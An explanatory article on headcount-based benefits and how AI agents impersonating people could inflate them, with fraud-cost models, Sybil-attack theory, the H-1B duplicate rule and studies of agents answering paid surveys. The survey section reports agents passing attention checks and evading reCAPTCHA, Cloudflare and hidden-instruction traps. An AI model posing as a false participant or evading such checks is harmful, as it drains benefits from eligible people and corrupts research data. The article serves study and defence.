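# Headcount-Based Public Benefits and AI Agents That Can Pose as People

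## How money and places are allocated by headcount

Headcount-based allocation is any rule that gives money, places or political weight according to the number of people enrolled, claiming or counted. Examples include student grants, unemployment benefit, funding for schools and family doctors, the division of seats in a legislature, and the visa lotteries some countries run. Governments like these rules because counting people is a cheap way to estimate need, since a doctor with twice as many patients, for example, has very roughly twice the work.

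A headcount is unreliable when it includes false participants. A false participant is an entry counted as a person that does not correspond to a distinct, consenting person taking part. Familiar examples are "ghost students" on a college's books and "ghost patients" on a doctor's list. The definition does not require intent, so it includes the entry for a patient who emigrated years ago and was left on the list by mistake.

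Faking a participant through months of forms, emails and coursework used to take a lot of a person's time. AI agents, software systems built on language models that carry out many-step tasks without a person directing each step, now do much of that work cheaply. How much this matters depends on what a programme asks of its participants, which varies widely.

### Four kinds of headcount

The simplest headcount-based benefit is a payment to each person who qualifies. The Pell Grant, the main US federal grant for undergraduates from poorer families, is worth up to $7,395 for 2026–27, according to *Don't Miss Out on Federal Pell Grants*, a guide from Federal Student Aid, the Education Department office that runs it. Unemployment benefits averaged $492.33 a week for 15.88 weeks over the year to July 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Labor, or about $7,800 a claim. Dividing the $34.4 billion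 that states paid in 2025 by the 5.3 million beneficiaries gives about $6,500 each. The differences between states are larger than the difference between these averages. The maximum weekly benefit is $235 in Mississippi and $1,152 in Washington state, according to *UI Benefits Have Not Kept Up With the Rise in Unemployment*, from the workers' advocacy group NELP.

Other programmes pay a provider for each person on its roll. Many governments fund schools by the number of pupils on the register. Family doctors in England receive a core payment of £130.07 a year per weighted patient, up from £123.34, according to NHS England's *Implementing the 2026/27 GP Contract changes to personal medical services* (2026). A weighted patient is a unit of expected workload, so a frail 85-year-old counts as more than one and a healthy young man as less than one. American health insurers receive a much larger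 sum per head through the advance premium tax credit, a federal subsidy that lowers the customer's monthly bill. *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025), a report from GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, puts the 2024 cost at nearly $124 billion for about 19.5 million enrollees, or roughly $6,360 each. The subsidy goes straight to the insurer, so the enrollee never handles the money, and this affects what gets checked.

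Under a different kind of rule, a government uses census counts to divide a fixed total. Suppose it splits a fund T between regions by population, with P people in all and p of them in one region. If that region adds f false residents, its share rises from p/P to (p + f)/(P + f). For small f, the region gains about (T/P) × f × (1 − p/P). If the fund is $1 billion and there are ten regions of a million people each, adding 10,000 false residents to one region gains it about $900,000, or $90 per false resident, and each of the other nine loses about $100,000. The treasury spends the same amount either way, so nothing in its accounts looks wrong. Legislative seats are allocated in whole numbers, so most false residents would change nothing, but a fairly small number could move a seat if their state was close to gaining or losing one.

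The last kind of benefit is a limited number of places, such as seats in a college course or visas in a lottery. According to the National Law Review, the US diversity visa programme distributes 55,000 immigrant visas a year by random selection. False entries in such a draw harm the other applicants. If 100 people enter a draw for ten places, each has a 10% chance. An operator who adds 100 false entries cuts each person's chance to 5% and can expect to win five of the places. Course seats are often given out first come, first served, which favours whoever fills in the form fastest.

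These kinds overlap in practice. One false student at a community college can collect a federal grant, take a seat that a real student wanted, and raise the enrolment figure on which the college's funding may depend. The college may therefore gain funding from a fraud that also harms it.

### The five steps

Between a false participant and anything of value there are at most five steps:

1. **Identity.** The programme checks that the applicant is the real person whose details are on the form (identity proofing) and that the same person is not already enrolled (deduplication). A real person who signs up twice passes the first check and fails the second.
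2. **Eligibility.** The applicant meets the conditions, such as low income, a lost job or residence in the area.
3. **Evidence of taking part.** The participant attends, logs in, hands in work or certifies something every week.
4. **Payout.** Money reaches an account, or a place goes to its holder.
5. **Later audit.** Somebody goes back over the entries and can strike them out or demand repayment.

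Payments to individuals usually have all five, though not always in that order or with equal force. In student aid, the Education Department has scored each new application for fraud risk while the applicant fills it in since April 26, 2026. According to Federal Student Aid's *FAFSA Real-Time Fraud Detection* (2026), applicants at low or moderate risk don't have to show a document. High-risk applicants must present a government ID and appear on a live camera, in a single sitting on a phone or tablet. If they fail or give up, the department rejects the form. The department rejects applicants at the highest risk without offering the camera check. Rejected applicants in both groups can still prove who they are through a college's financial aid office. For most applicants, then, the identity step is only a statistical estimate of fraud risk based on the form, and a college that wants a stronger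 check has to do its own. George Washington University, for example, prefers to check a photo ID in person, with a video call as the fallback, according to Federal Student Aid's *Best Practices for Institutions to Prevent FAFSA Fraud* (2026).

Under the rules in Federal Student Aid's *Calculating Pell Grants*, colleges pay the grant in instalments, and a student who does not enrol for a payment period gets no money for that period. A false student therefore has to stay enrolled to keep receiving payments.

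Unemployment benefit has the same steps, but the third is more unusual because claimants must keep showing that they still have no job, in practice through a weekly declaration. Eligibility is easier to verify, since the state can compare the claim with wages that employers reported earlier. Identity checks vary, partly because states run the system and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), finance the regular benefit through state payroll taxes. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Announcement of Enhancements to Identity Verification Services and Funding Opportunity* (2026) offers states an optional shared service in which claimants either match a selfie to their photo ID online or finish the check at a post office. In March 2026, 22 states used the earlier version and another 25 states and territories had until the end of September to sign on. The timing of the check also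 varies. New Mexico Department of Workforce Solutions' *Identity Verification Required for All New Unemployment Insurance Claims* gives claimants ten days after filing to verify, so a claim exists before the state has confirmed who filed it.

When the money goes to providers, the step most often missing is evidence that the person takes part. A practice earns its £130.07 whether or not the patient visits, and an insurer earns its subsidy whether or not the customer sees a doctor. This is a deliberate and sensible way to avoid rewarding doctors for making people come in, but it removes the most natural sign that a person exists. Until the end of 2025, the poorest subsidised enrollees could also get a standard plan with no premium, so there was no monthly payment to serve as evidence either. Payout is no obstacle, because the money goes to an established organisation with a bank account and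 a contract. The remaining safeguards are the checks at enrolment and the audit. For the insurance subsidy, GAO describes a system that compares the applicant's Social Security number and stated income with government records and requires documents only if something does not match. A tax return later reconciles the subsidy with actual income. English practices have a lighter procedure. *GP contract changes England 2026/27*, from the BMA, the doctors' union, describes a new duty to put every registration through one national online system, including those that arrive on paper. A single system should make duplicates easier to find, but it does little about people who joined honestly and then moved away.

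A census has hardly any of the five steps in the usual sense. Residents do not prove who they are, eligibility amounts to living somewhere, and the person who fills in the form receives no money. The US Census Bureau checks the address. In 2020 it mailed most households a 12-digit code for responding online, but people could also respond without one. National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) counts 17.6 million households that did so, and the bureau discarded 3.6% of those responses because it could not match or verify the address. That figure does not measure fraud, since a mistyped or new address can fail the same check. The address check also cannot catch a made-up extra child at a real house. After the census, the bureau runs an independent sample survey to estimate errors in the count, but this does not remove individual false entries.

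Lotteries check eligibility only after the draw. Entering the diversity visa lottery is cheap, and a consular officer examines only the winners, so false entries lower everyone else's odds before anyone checks them. The State Department has tried to check identity earlier. Its rule for the 2027 lottery, in force since April 10, 2026, requires most entrants to upload a passport scan and pay $1. No one knows yet how well this works. *Green card update* (Rahman, 2026) reported on November 2 that registration had still not opened and that an appeals court had frozen an order to open it. Separately, *Court Sets DV-2027 Registration Dates as Lawmaker Seeks Lottery Repeal* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that guidance of August 31 had paused all diversity visas.

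| Programme | Who gets the money or place | Rough amount per head | Checks and their timing | Amount from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pell Grant (US) | Student, through the college | Up to $7,395 a year, 2026–27 | Risk score at application; ID and camera if high-risk; enrolment before each instalment | Federal Student Aid |
| Unemployment benefit (US) | Claimant | $492 a week for about 16 weeks | Identity at or soon after filing, depending on the state; wage records; weekly declaration | U.S. Department of Labor |
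| Advance premium tax credit (US) | Health insurer | About $6,360 a year, 2024 | Data matching at application; documents after a mismatch; tax return later | GAO |
| Family doctor core funding (England) | Practice | £130.07 a year per weighted patient | Details at registration; no visit needed | NHS England |
| Census (US) | States and localities | A share of House seats and funds, no set sum | Address at response; sample survey afterwards | National Academies |
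| Diversity visa (US) | Entrant | One of 55,000 visas a year | Passport scan and $1 at entry, from the 2027 lottery; eligibility after selection | National Law Review |

### Whose identity, and who is behind it

An operator who wants a false participant needs a name for it, which can come from three sources. One is a stolen identity, meaning a real person's details used without consent. It tends to pass data matching, because the records are genuine, but tends to fail a check that compares a live face with a document. The victim may also complain when a letter arrives about a benefit they never claimed.

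An invented identity, which the fraud-prevention industry calls a synthetic identity, is a made-up person, sometimes built partly from real details. Nobody complains when one is used to claim benefits. A purely fictional person has no tax or Social Security record, so this kind of identity works best in programmes that do not check for one.

In identity rental, a real person lets someone else use their details or credential, usually for payment. Identity proofing cannot catch this even when it works perfectly, because the document is genuine, the face matches, and the owner will come to the counter if asked. Deduplication catches it only if the same person rents out their identity twice for the same programme. Otherwise, the programme has to detect that the person who enrolled is not the one taking part.

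Who inflates the count matters just as much. An outsider has to get each fake participant past whatever checks exist. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack when one outsider presents many identities to a system that assumes each is a separate person. A provider padding its own roll has a much easier task. It already has the names of real pupils or patients, often keeps the attendance register itself, and can be paid without opening a new account. It may not need to forge anything, because it can pad the roll by failing to remove people who have left, which stricter identity checks on applicants do little to prevent.

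In the US federal marketplace, insurance brokers submit applications for customers, and insurers pay them for the enrolments. Most enrolments there involve a broker. Brokers must record the customer's consent, but as GAO describes the rules, they hand over that record when the government asks for it. Like a provider, a dishonest broker has access to real people's details.

### What an AI agent adds

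Automated fraud is much older than language models. A scripted bot can submit thousands of forms, but its author has to decide in advance what goes in each box. The bot breaks when the page changes, and it can't answer an aid officer who writes back to ask why the address is in another state.

An AI agent in December 2026 can take a goal in ordinary language and work out what to click on each page. It can get through an unfamiliar form and recover from error messages. It can answer an aid officer's email, write essays and discussion posts for a whole term, sit online quizzes, and hold a phone conversation in a synthetic voice. It can also keep notes on hundreds of invented people to keep each one consistent from month to month. Patient human fraudsters could already do all of this, but one operator no longer needs a roomful of them.

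Agents mainly weaken evidence of participation. Coursework and correspondence worked as a check largely because they were tedious to fake, and agents can now fake them with little effort wherever they happen online. The effect on identity checks is mixed. Agents make applications quicker to fill in, and image and video generators can imitate documents and faces on a screen, but software cannot appear in person at a post office counter. Eligibility checks change less than one might expect, because an agent that gives plausible, consistent answers about a job still cannot by itself put a wage record into an employer's past filings. Payment still requires an account that a bank has agreed to open. During an audit, an agent can answer letters and questionnaires but cannot meet an investigator who visits in person.

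This suggests that agents change some programmes much more than others. Online colleges look the most affected, because a student may interact with them only through text for months. A doctor's list has no third step for an agent to make easier, and a provider could always enter a false name in its own register, so agents would probably help there only by writing records more likely to convince an auditor. A census form is short enough that a script could complete it without an agent.

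Detecting an agent is also different from detecting a false participant. A real, eligible claimant with limited English or no patience for government websites may well have an agent fill in the form. A programme that blocked all automated form-filling would exclude such people. This is one form of wrongful exclusion, in which a check refuses, delays or deters a real, eligible person.

Official statements about AI in benefit fraud also need careful reading. Bloomberg Government's *Education Department Initiates Student Aid Fraud Detection Tool* (2026) reports that the department claims to have prevented $1 billion in student aid theft in 2025, including attempts by "AI bots". That term could mean anything from an old-fashioned script to a capable agent. The $1 billion is evidence about the attempt rate (the share of applications that are false), which can be far higher than the loss rate (the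 share of money that reaches false participants).

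## What a false participant costs and earns

The expected profit from one attempt to enter a false participant is

s·b − c − q·L

where b is the payment, s is the chance that the programme pays it, and c is the cost of creating the identity and keeping it going. The last term covers punishment: q is the chance of getting caught and L is what the operator then loses, which could be anything from a closed account to a prison sentence. Setting the profit to zero gives the break-even success rate, (c + q·L)/b. An operator who succeeds more often than that makes money on average, even if most attempts fail.

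If an online survey pays $1.50 per response, software can complete it for 5 cents, and there is no penalty for getting caught, false responses break even when 3.3% of them are accepted (0.05/1.50). The survey company would have to reject more than 29 of every 30 false responses to make them unprofitable.

A grant is worth far more, but a false student also costs more to run. The first instalment of a maximum Pell Grant is about $3,700 in a two-term year. If a false student costs $200 and there is no penalty, the break-even success rate is 5.4%. If there is also a 5% chance of losing $20,000, the expected penalty (q·L) is $1,000 and the break-even rate rises to 32%.

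If AI agents cut the $200 cost to $20, the break-even rate falls tenfold to 0.5% without the penalty, but only from 32% to 28% with it. Cheap agents therefore matter most to operators who face little penalty, such as those in countries that won't extradite them.

A low break-even rate also means an operator can fail often and still break even. At 5.4% it takes about 19 attempts to get one payment, and at 0.5% it takes about 185. A college could see ten times as many false applications without losing more money, though its staff would still have to sort through them.

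The formula treats c as a single payment, but operators pay it in stages, so an early check saves money for both them and the college. If an application costs $20 and a term of coursework $180, and the college rejects 80% of false applications immediately, the average attempt costs $20 + 0.2 × $180 = $56. The formula also treats attempts as independent, but an aid officer who spots one false student may look for others with the same address or writing style, so 500 false students can be much riskier per head than one.

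### What makes up the cost

The cost c has six main parts, and AI agents affect them very unevenly:

| Part of the cost | What AI makes cheaper | What AI leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Forms, emails, coursework, keeping each identity consistent | Anything that requires turning up in person |
| Personal data | Sorting real details, making up plausible ones | Getting hold of details that match government records |
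| Documents | Images for upload | Genuine documents, and physical ones that an official can handle |
| Phone numbers | Answering calls and texts | The number itself, which a phone company has to issue |
| Bank accounts | The paperwork of opening one | The bank's consent, and its power to freeze the money |
| Accomplices | Finding and coordinating them | Their fee, and the risk that one of them talks |

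The total cost can't fall below the cost of the parts that AI doesn't make cheaper. Suppose creating a false student costs $200, of which $150 is labour. If an agent does the labour for $5, the total falls to $55. Even if the labour were free, the total would still be $50.

How much c falls therefore depends on what the programme requires. On a survey site that requires only an email address and some answers, almost all of the cost is labour, so nearly all of it can disappear. An unemployment claim still requires a matching wage record and a bank account. A clinic that pads its own list had almost no costs to begin with, so c has little room to fall.

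If a programme's checks force operators to rent identities from real people, agents don't lower the rental fee. They may raise it, because cheaper labour makes rented identities more profitable, so operators would compete for them.

Some costs are also shared across identities, so the hundredth can cost much less than the first. An operator sets up the software once, and several false claimants can use one bank account if the programme allows it.

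### Sharing out a fixed pool

In an open-ended programme like Pell, the thousandth false student brings in as much money as the first, and taxpayers cover the added cost. In a fixed pool, each new entry shrinks everyone's share. Suppose a programme divides a sum F equally among N real people and m false ones, so that each entry receives F/(N + m). If anyone can add a false entry at a cost of c, operators keep adding them until F/(N + m) falls to c.

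With F = $10 million, N = 10,000 and c = $200, the number of entries grows to 50,000, of which 40,000 are false. Each real person's share falls from $1,000 to $200. The false entries collect $8 million but cost $8 million to create, so the operators as a group make no profit. Real people lose $8 million, and the operators spend most of it on computing, stolen data and labour.

Under free entry, a real person's share ends up equal to c, whatever the size of the pool. If the government doubled the pool to $20 million, there would be 90,000 false entries and each real person would still get $200.

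A single operator with no rivals would stop much earlier, because each new false entry also dilutes the ones already in the pool. The operator's profit is m·F/(N + m) − c·m. Setting its derivative, F·N/(N + m)² − c, to zero gives

m = √(FN/c) − N

or about 12,400 false entries. The next table adds cases with a few rival operators, each choosing the most profitable number of entries given what the others do.

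| Who adds false entries | False entries | Share per entry | Total for real people | Spent on false entries | Operators' profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | $1,000 | $10.0m | $0 | $0 |
| One operator | 12,400 | $447 | $4.5m | $2.5m | $3.1m |
| Two operators | 22,700 | $306 | $3.1m | $4.5m | $2.4m |
| Ten operators | 36,100 | $217 | $2.2m | $7.2m | $0.6m |
| Anyone (free entry) | 40,000 | $200 | $2.0m | $8.0m | $0 |

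Real people do better when only one operator adds false entries, though they still lose more than half of the pool. If agents cut c from $200 to $20, each real person would receive $20 under free entry and $141 under a single operator. If c were at least $1,000, the amount each person would receive from an honest pool, nobody would add false entries.

These examples assume that every false entry gets paid and nobody gets caught. If each attempt succeeds with probability s and carries an expected penalty q·L, then under free entry a real person's share settles at (c + q·L)/s. A check that stops three out of four false entries therefore raises the share from $200 to $800, even with no penalty, because it makes each successful entry four times as expensive. Operators make 10,000 attempts and 2,500 get through.

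In the model, identities also cost the same however many an operator buys, but stolen ones that pass a records check probably get scarcer as the operator buys more. N is fixed, though some real people would stop applying for $200 if the form took a day. Any competent administrator who expected 10,000 entries and received 50,000 would also investigate. Few government programmes let an outsider collect a personal share of a fixed sum, so cryptocurrency token giveaways are closer to the model.

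### Why extra names are hard to prevent

Computer scientists met this problem in networks that keep copies of a file on several computers, which only helps if they really are different computers. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), considered participants who know each other only through messages and have no central authority to vouch for anyone. In that setting, the only direct way to show that two names belong to different participants is to set a task that a single participant could not do for both. Douceur proved four limits on this approach:

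- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ρ participants.
- If the tests happen at different times, an attacker can pass as any number, because the same resources are free again for the next test.
- If the network accepts anyone for whom q existing members vouch, then q attackers can vouch for as many false names as they like.
- If honest members don't coordinate when they run their tests, even the weakest attacker can pass as several participants. With 1,000 honest members and q = 10, the number is 100.

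Preventing false names without an authority would require participants with nearly equal resources and tests that everyone runs at once. Douceur considers neither condition realistic in a large system.

Weekly coursework is a test of this kind, and it used to measure human time. A fraudster working sixty hours a week might do the work of ten students who each put in six, so ρ was about ten. The paper opens with a line from Judith Donath, who reports a claim that people can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create." Agents supply both, so for online coursework ρ now depends mostly on how much computing an operator can afford.

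The impossibility result doesn't strictly apply to governments, because they have a central authority. But an authority doesn't by itself ensure that each person gets only one identity. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, that takes a manual or in-person process in practice, which can be slow and costly, and the authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

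In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied people who abandon a bad name for a new one. In their model, members of a large group meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat, and everyone can see the record attached to each name. Nearly everyone cooperates when names are permanent, because a cheat suffers for it later. If people can change names at will, a cheat can come back as a newcomer, so veterans have to treat all newcomers badly enough to make starting again unattractive. The paper calls this "paying dues".

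They proved that no stable arrangement does significantly better if the group is large, honest mistakes are rare but do happen, and fewer than 30% of members leave each period. If a fraction α of members leaves each period, the best average payoff is 1 − α/(2 − α), where full cooperation scores 1. When a tenth of members leave, the loss is about 5%.

The dues in a benefit programme might be a waiting period before the first payment, which would burden people who have just lost their jobs. They would also work less well than in the model, since a false claimant may need only one payment and has no reason to keep the identity in good standing afterwards.

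An entry fee is another form of dues. Friedman and Resnick show that when people differ in wealth, a fee large enough to stop rich cheats also keeps out poor honest people, which would be a serious drawback in a programme meant for the poor. They prefer a system in which an intermediary issues each person one permanent pseudonym without learning what the pseudonym is. This restores cooperation in their model, but the intermediary still has to know that nobody has applied twice.

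Another approach is to design the rules so that extra names don't pay. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) studies online auctions in which one bidder can use several email addresses. It defines an auction as false-name-proof if every bidder does best by bidding honestly under one name, whatever the others do.

In a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, each winner pays the loss that their presence causes the other bidders. In one example, two items are for sale. Ann values each at $7 and the pair at $14, while Bob only wants the pair and values it at $12. If Ann bids under her own name, she wins both items and pays $12, which is what Bob loses. If she bids $7 for one item as herself and $7 for the other under a false name, she still wins both but pays less. If either name were absent, Bob would win the pair, which is worth $12 to him. With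 both names present, the other name wins an item valued at $7. Each name therefore pays the $5 difference, so Ann pays $10 in total and saves $2.

Yokoo and colleagues proved that when bidders can bid on combinations of goods, no false-name-proof auction always gives the goods to the people who value them most. They also found that the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction is safe if extra bidders add less to the total value the more bidders there already are. This holds, for example, when the items are identical and each further one is worth no more to a buyer than the last. In their model, bidders can invent people but not impersonate real ones, so this safety result does not cover stolen identities.

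Equal payment per identity is the hardest case for this approach. An auction can use the bids to adjust what everyone pays, so a false bid sometimes costs the bidder more than it gains, but a flat payment leaves nothing to adjust. If each name receives b and an extra name costs c, someone with k names collects k·b, and each extra name earns b − c. In a fixed pool F with n other entries, k names receive k·F/(n + k), which always rises with k. If names are free, the only equal payment that gives nobody a reason to add another is zero. To pay more than that, the programme has to make extra names expensive or detect them.

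In *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, Conitzer proposed checking only selected groups of entries to see whether they come from different people, with the groups chosen so that nobody gains from using several names. This can save work in an auction where many combinations of false bids would be unprofitable anyway. It probably saves much less when everyone receives an equal payment, because any two entries might belong to one person, and an extra entry always brings that person another payment.

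In *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, Conitzer and Yokoo (2010) recommend combining careful rule design with other techniques because they expect that organisations wanting as many users as possible will avoid burdensome checks. Benefit agencies have a stronger reason to be careful with such checks, which can deter people who are entitled to the money.

### The H-1B lottery

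A lottery for limited places has a simpler remedy, at least when the organiser can tell that the same person has been entered more than once. The H-1B visa lets US employers hire foreign workers for jobs that normally need a degree. Congress caps new visas at 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced US degrees. Since 2020, employers have entered workers in the lottery through a short online registration, which at first cost $10. The lottery originally selected registrations rather than people, so a worker with several prospective employers had several chances. This was legal if the job offers were genuine and the employers weren't colluding.

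If each registration wins with probability p, a worker with k registrations has a chance of about 1 − (1 − p)^k. According to official figures in the Federal Register (2023), 26% of workers with one registration won a place in the lottery for fiscal year 2023, compared with 97% of those with ten or more. One worker had 83 registrations. Two years earlier, workers with one registration had a 45% chance. Part of that fall came from growth in the number of workers, from about 253,000 to 357,000, but the share with more than one registration also rose from 5% to 14%.

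At 2023 odds, a second registration raised a worker's chance from 26% to about 46%. The $10 fee was worth paying for anyone who valued the place at more than about $50. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had proposed raising the fee to $215, which would have raised that threshold to about $1,100. Many workers would probably still have found the fee well worth paying, although these figures exclude the cost of finding another willing employer.

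The Federal Register also describes 13 companies that kept registering the same people. For 2023, each registered between 526 and 563 workers, nearly all of whom other companies had also registered. Together, the companies won 2,510 selections but filed only 107 visa petitions. A worker selected through several employers needs only one of them to file, which explains some of the gap, but 107 petitions is still very few when one company alone had registered 563 people. DHS concluded that many of the job offers may not have been genuine.

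The remedy was DHS's *Improving the H-1B Registration Selection Process and Program Integrity* (2024), a rule that took effect that March. It enters each worker in the draw once, however many employers register them. If the worker wins, all of those employers may file a petition. Each worker must also use the same passport or travel document for every registration. Employers could previously omit the passport number by stating that the worker didn't have a passport. DHS first proposed to accept only passports, then added travel documents after commenters pointed out that this would shut out refugees and stateless people.

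USCIS (2024), the immigration agency that runs the lottery, published counts from before and after the change:

| | Fiscal year 2024 | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible registrations | 758,994 | 470,342 |
| Workers | about 446,000 | about 442,000 |
| Employers | about 52,000 | about 52,700 |
| Registrations per worker | 1.70 | 1.06 |

Registrations beyond one per worker fell 91%, from about 313,000 to 28,000, while the number of workers hardly changed. USCIS gives much of the credit to the new rule and some to its fraud investigations. The steady number of workers supports this, since a general fall in demand would have reduced it too.

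These were duplicates of real people, so matching passport numbers was enough to find them. The same rule would be less effective against an operator with a thousand invented workers, each with a different passport number. USCIS would then depend on the petition stage, when the employer has to submit evidence of the passport. AI agents were also irrelevant to the scheme because the form was so short that labour was never a significant cost.

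Registrations have fallen further since, to 343,981 for 2026 and 211,600 for 2027, according to the human resources association SHRM. The 2027 figure is of little use for measuring duplicates, because two other things changed that year. Hindustan Times' *H-1B visa update* (2026) reports that employers had to pay $100,000 for each petition. Under DHS's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025), a worker now enters the draw one to four times, depending on how the offered wage compares with local pay for the occupation. An inflated wage offer therefore improves a worker's odds, although an extra employer no longer does.

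## Paid surveys: AI agents answering as people

Filling in a paid online survey takes enough work for cheap labour to matter, unlike filling in the H-1B registration form. Pollsters, academics and marketing firms buy answers from companies that run panels, which are lists of people who have signed up to fill in questionnaires, often for a dollar or two each. The money seldom comes from a public budget, but paid surveys resemble a headcount-based benefit because each apparent person earns a payment. They are also unusually well measured, since researchers write the questionnaires and can put tests in them.

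### What the agents can do

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) tested an agent built on OpenAI's o4-mini model. One part of the software reads each page and enters the answers. The other part decides what to answer, based on a made-up person's traits, such as age, education and income, and on that person's earlier answers. Each main experiment used 300 made-up people, whose traits roughly followed census proportions.

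Survey companies screen out careless people and simple bots with attention checks, which are questions that anyone reading properly should get right. The agent took 20 of these checks 300 times each and made ten mistakes in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It never claimed an impossible experience, such as a visit to the moon. It also declined 97.7% of the tasks that language models find easy and most people find hard, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly.

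The answers mostly fitted the invented people. Those with postgraduate degrees named 95.5% of state capitals correctly, compared with 30% for those who had not finished high school. Overall, they named 74.8% correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for real people. A group of agents might therefore look odd even when each one looks plausible.

The 99.8% measures the quality of the answers, but an operator needs more than that to get paid. Westwood did not open accounts on any panel. To save time, he also skipped the part of the software that fills in the page in the main experiments, although he showed separately that it could enter data into Qualtrics, a widely used survey program. The paper has no side-by-side comparison with a large human sample, and Westwood does not claim that agents are already common on panels.

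Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, ran the whole process in a web browser. They used their own survey, however, and again no panel accounts. The survey asked about attitudes to AI, and 3,242 Americans had already completed it through Prolific, a large panel company. In January and February 2026, the team gave it to nine agent set-ups, 40 times each. Three set-ups were fully open, with a downloadable model and free software running on the team's own computer. Two combined the free software with a commercial model, and four were commercial agents.

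Each of the nine set-ups failed at least one check, but no check caught them all. Google's reCAPTCHA flagged two of the commercial agents in every run and the fully open set-ups in 8–30% of runs, but never flagged three others. Cloudflare's bot detection caught none of the set-ups. A hidden instruction caught all five set-ups that used the free software in every run, but none of the commercial agents.

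Written answers separated agents from people best. The team converted each written answer into numbers that represent its meaning, then measured how far the average agent was from the average person. All nine set-ups were much further from people on written answers than on timing or ratings. The median distance, in standardised units, was 21.1 for the fully open set-ups and 16.0 for the commercial agents.

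However, judging a single respondent is harder than telling two averages apart. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that detectors did little better than chance on answers from agents playing an assigned character. Combining four cues across all of a respondent's answers raised the average score from 0.61 to 0.75. The score is the probability that the detector rates a random AI respondent as more suspicious than a random human one, so guessing would score 0.5. At 0.75, the detector still ranks one pair in four wrongly, and a company that withheld payment on that basis would leave many real people unpaid.

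All the models in the Westwood and Rilla experiments date from 2024 or 2025. Newer models probably write more convincingly, so the advantage of written answers may already have shrunk.

### What each completed survey costs

Westwood estimated that it costs about 5 cents to have an AI agent complete a typical survey that pays $1.50. The 3.3% break-even rate in the earlier example comes from these figures. Rilla and colleagues found that fully open set-ups cost only the electricity to run them, while the others cost between $0.04 and $1.81 a survey.

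The highest figure comes from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), in which an expert built an agent with full knowledge of the survey's tests and unlimited practice on the survey. The tests never caught the finished agent, which did not attempt to get past reCAPTCHA. The agent took 22.5 minutes on average, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 for a survey that paid $1.

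| Agent | Cost per survey | Payment | Share of responses that must be paid to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three fully open set-ups (Rilla and colleagues) | Electricity only | About $1 | Close to 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with free software (Rilla and colleagues) | $0.04 | About $1 | 4% |
| Browser Use (Rilla and colleagues) | $0.048 | About $1 | 5% |
| o4-mini agent (Westwood) | $0.05 | $1.50 | 3% |
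| Perplexity Comet and GPT Agent (Rilla and colleagues) | $0.50 | About $1 | 50% |
| GPT-4o with free software (Rilla and colleagues) | $0.60 | About $1 | 60% |
| Manus 1.6 Lite (Rilla and colleagues) | $1.81 | About $1 | Loses money at any rate |
| Agent built with full knowledge of the tests (Zhang and colleagues) | $6.23 | $1 | Loses money at any rate |

The payment of about $1 is the £0.75 that Rilla's human participants received. None of the costs includes opening a panel account, and Rilla's costs also leave out the computer and the time to set it up.

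Accounts are probably the largest missing item. The fully open set-ups took about five to ten minutes per survey, so one computer running day and night could finish roughly 140 to 280 a day. One panel member taking that many would stand out, so the operator would need many accounts, each with its own way to receive money. Rilla and colleagues accordingly recommend that platforms verify identities more strictly.

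Secrecy also raises the operator's costs. In Zhang's study, six other experts built agents without seeing the tests, and the tests caught them every time. The agent that escaped detection would have to cost 84% less to break even, and a researcher who changed the tests could force its designer to start again. But prices for a given level of AI ability have tended to fall quickly, so $6.23 may not deter anyone for long.

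### How common they are

Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) conducted the largest count, recruiting 5,200 respondents in 13 groups from ten platforms for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, an automated check flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 of the groups. It flagged about 16% of the 400 from the other group, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The paper's abstract gives a range of 11–16% for Mechanical Turk.

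Even those flagged responses more likely came from old-fashioned scripted bots than from modern AI agents. Gordon told Retraction Watch that the responses showed low consistency, comprehension and honesty, whereas AI agents that took the same survey outperformed people on nearly all measures.

Prolific developed the check, which correctly identified all 125 agent-completed surveys in a trial and wrongly flagged none of 124 human ones. With samples of that size, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.4%, so false alarms alone could explain a flag rate below 1%. The check could also miss up to 2.4% of agents like those in the trial, and a far higher share of agents designed to avoid it.

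Zhang and colleagues (whose preprint listed Chen as first author) used tests that other researchers can inspect. They started with 12 and kept the five that nearly all verified people passed and many commercial agents failed. To learn how often the tests accuse real people, they gave the survey to 211 participants in person. They then ran it on seven platforms:

| Source of respondents | Responses | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five tests |
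|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

A failure rate is different from a share of agents. If the tests fail a fraction f of real people and catch a fraction t of agents, and a fraction r of all respondents fail, the share of agents is

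(r − f)/(t − f)

With f at 2.4% and t at 100%, this gives about 4% for Prolific and 40% for Mechanical Turk. If the tests caught only two-thirds of agents, as they did with one commercial agent that had human help, the estimates would rise to about 6% and 60%.

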